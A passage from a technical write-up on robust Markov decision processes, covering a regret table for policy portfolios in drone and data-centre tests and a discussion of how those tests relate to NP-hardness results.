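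To build a portfolio, Engelen and colleagues divide the range of the unknown parameters into cells and compute the best policy for the middle of each cell. They then estimate the regret of every policy in every cell, group the policies with similar results, and keep one from each group. They tested the method on a drone flying through uncertain wind and on the cooling of a data centre, each with two unknown parameters and 100 cells.

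| Problem | Regret with 1 policy | With 2 policies | With 5 policies | With 10 policies | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 98 states | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 44 s |
| Drone, 358 states | 0.091 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 384 s |
| Drone, 1,813 states | 0.126 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 2,358 s |
| Data centre, 330 states | 14.28 | 3.86 | 2.79 | 0.80 | 2,733 s |

A second policy removes most of the regret in three of the four problems. But the regret of a single policy was already small. In the data centre problem it was 14.28, less than 1% of the maximum return of 2,080. The maximum return in the drone problems is 100. These regrets were estimated from 1,000 randomly sampled kernels per test, so the true worst-case regret may be higher.

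Portfolio regret also does not count the trials needed to find the right policy. In the data-centre test, a bandit algorithm tried the policies in turn, running each for 100 steps at a time. With ten policies, it identified the best one only about half the time after 10,000 runs, although the one it recommended was almost as good. Someone who cannot restart after a bad run cannot use this method.

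### Which hardness results do the tests touch?

These results are consistent with the hardness proofs. Evaluating a fixed policy is hard when many unknowns are linked, but the portfolio tests have only two. In those tests, one could come close to the worst case of any one policy by trying 100 values of each parameter and solving the linear equations for all 10,000 combinations. The machine problem has 25 unknowns, so even ten values of each would give 10²⁵ combinations. The machine problem and the 5 × 5 grid come closest to the difficulty in the proofs, and the true worst case is unknown in both.

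Networks from the Hamiltonian-cycle proof would make a more precise test. If a large network is built around a hidden round trip through all N points, the worst-case return is known to be 1/(1 − γᴺ), so the difference between that number and an algorithm's answer would be its exact error. Neither Li and colleagues nor Engelen and colleagues ran this test.

The tests give even less evidence about how hard it is to choose a policy. Li's two-kernel proof concerns the exact optimum, while the tests measure approximate performance. The stronger result, that even a rough approximation is NP-hard, needs either a long list of kernels or costs that link the states, and neither the machine problem nor the portfolio tests has either feature.
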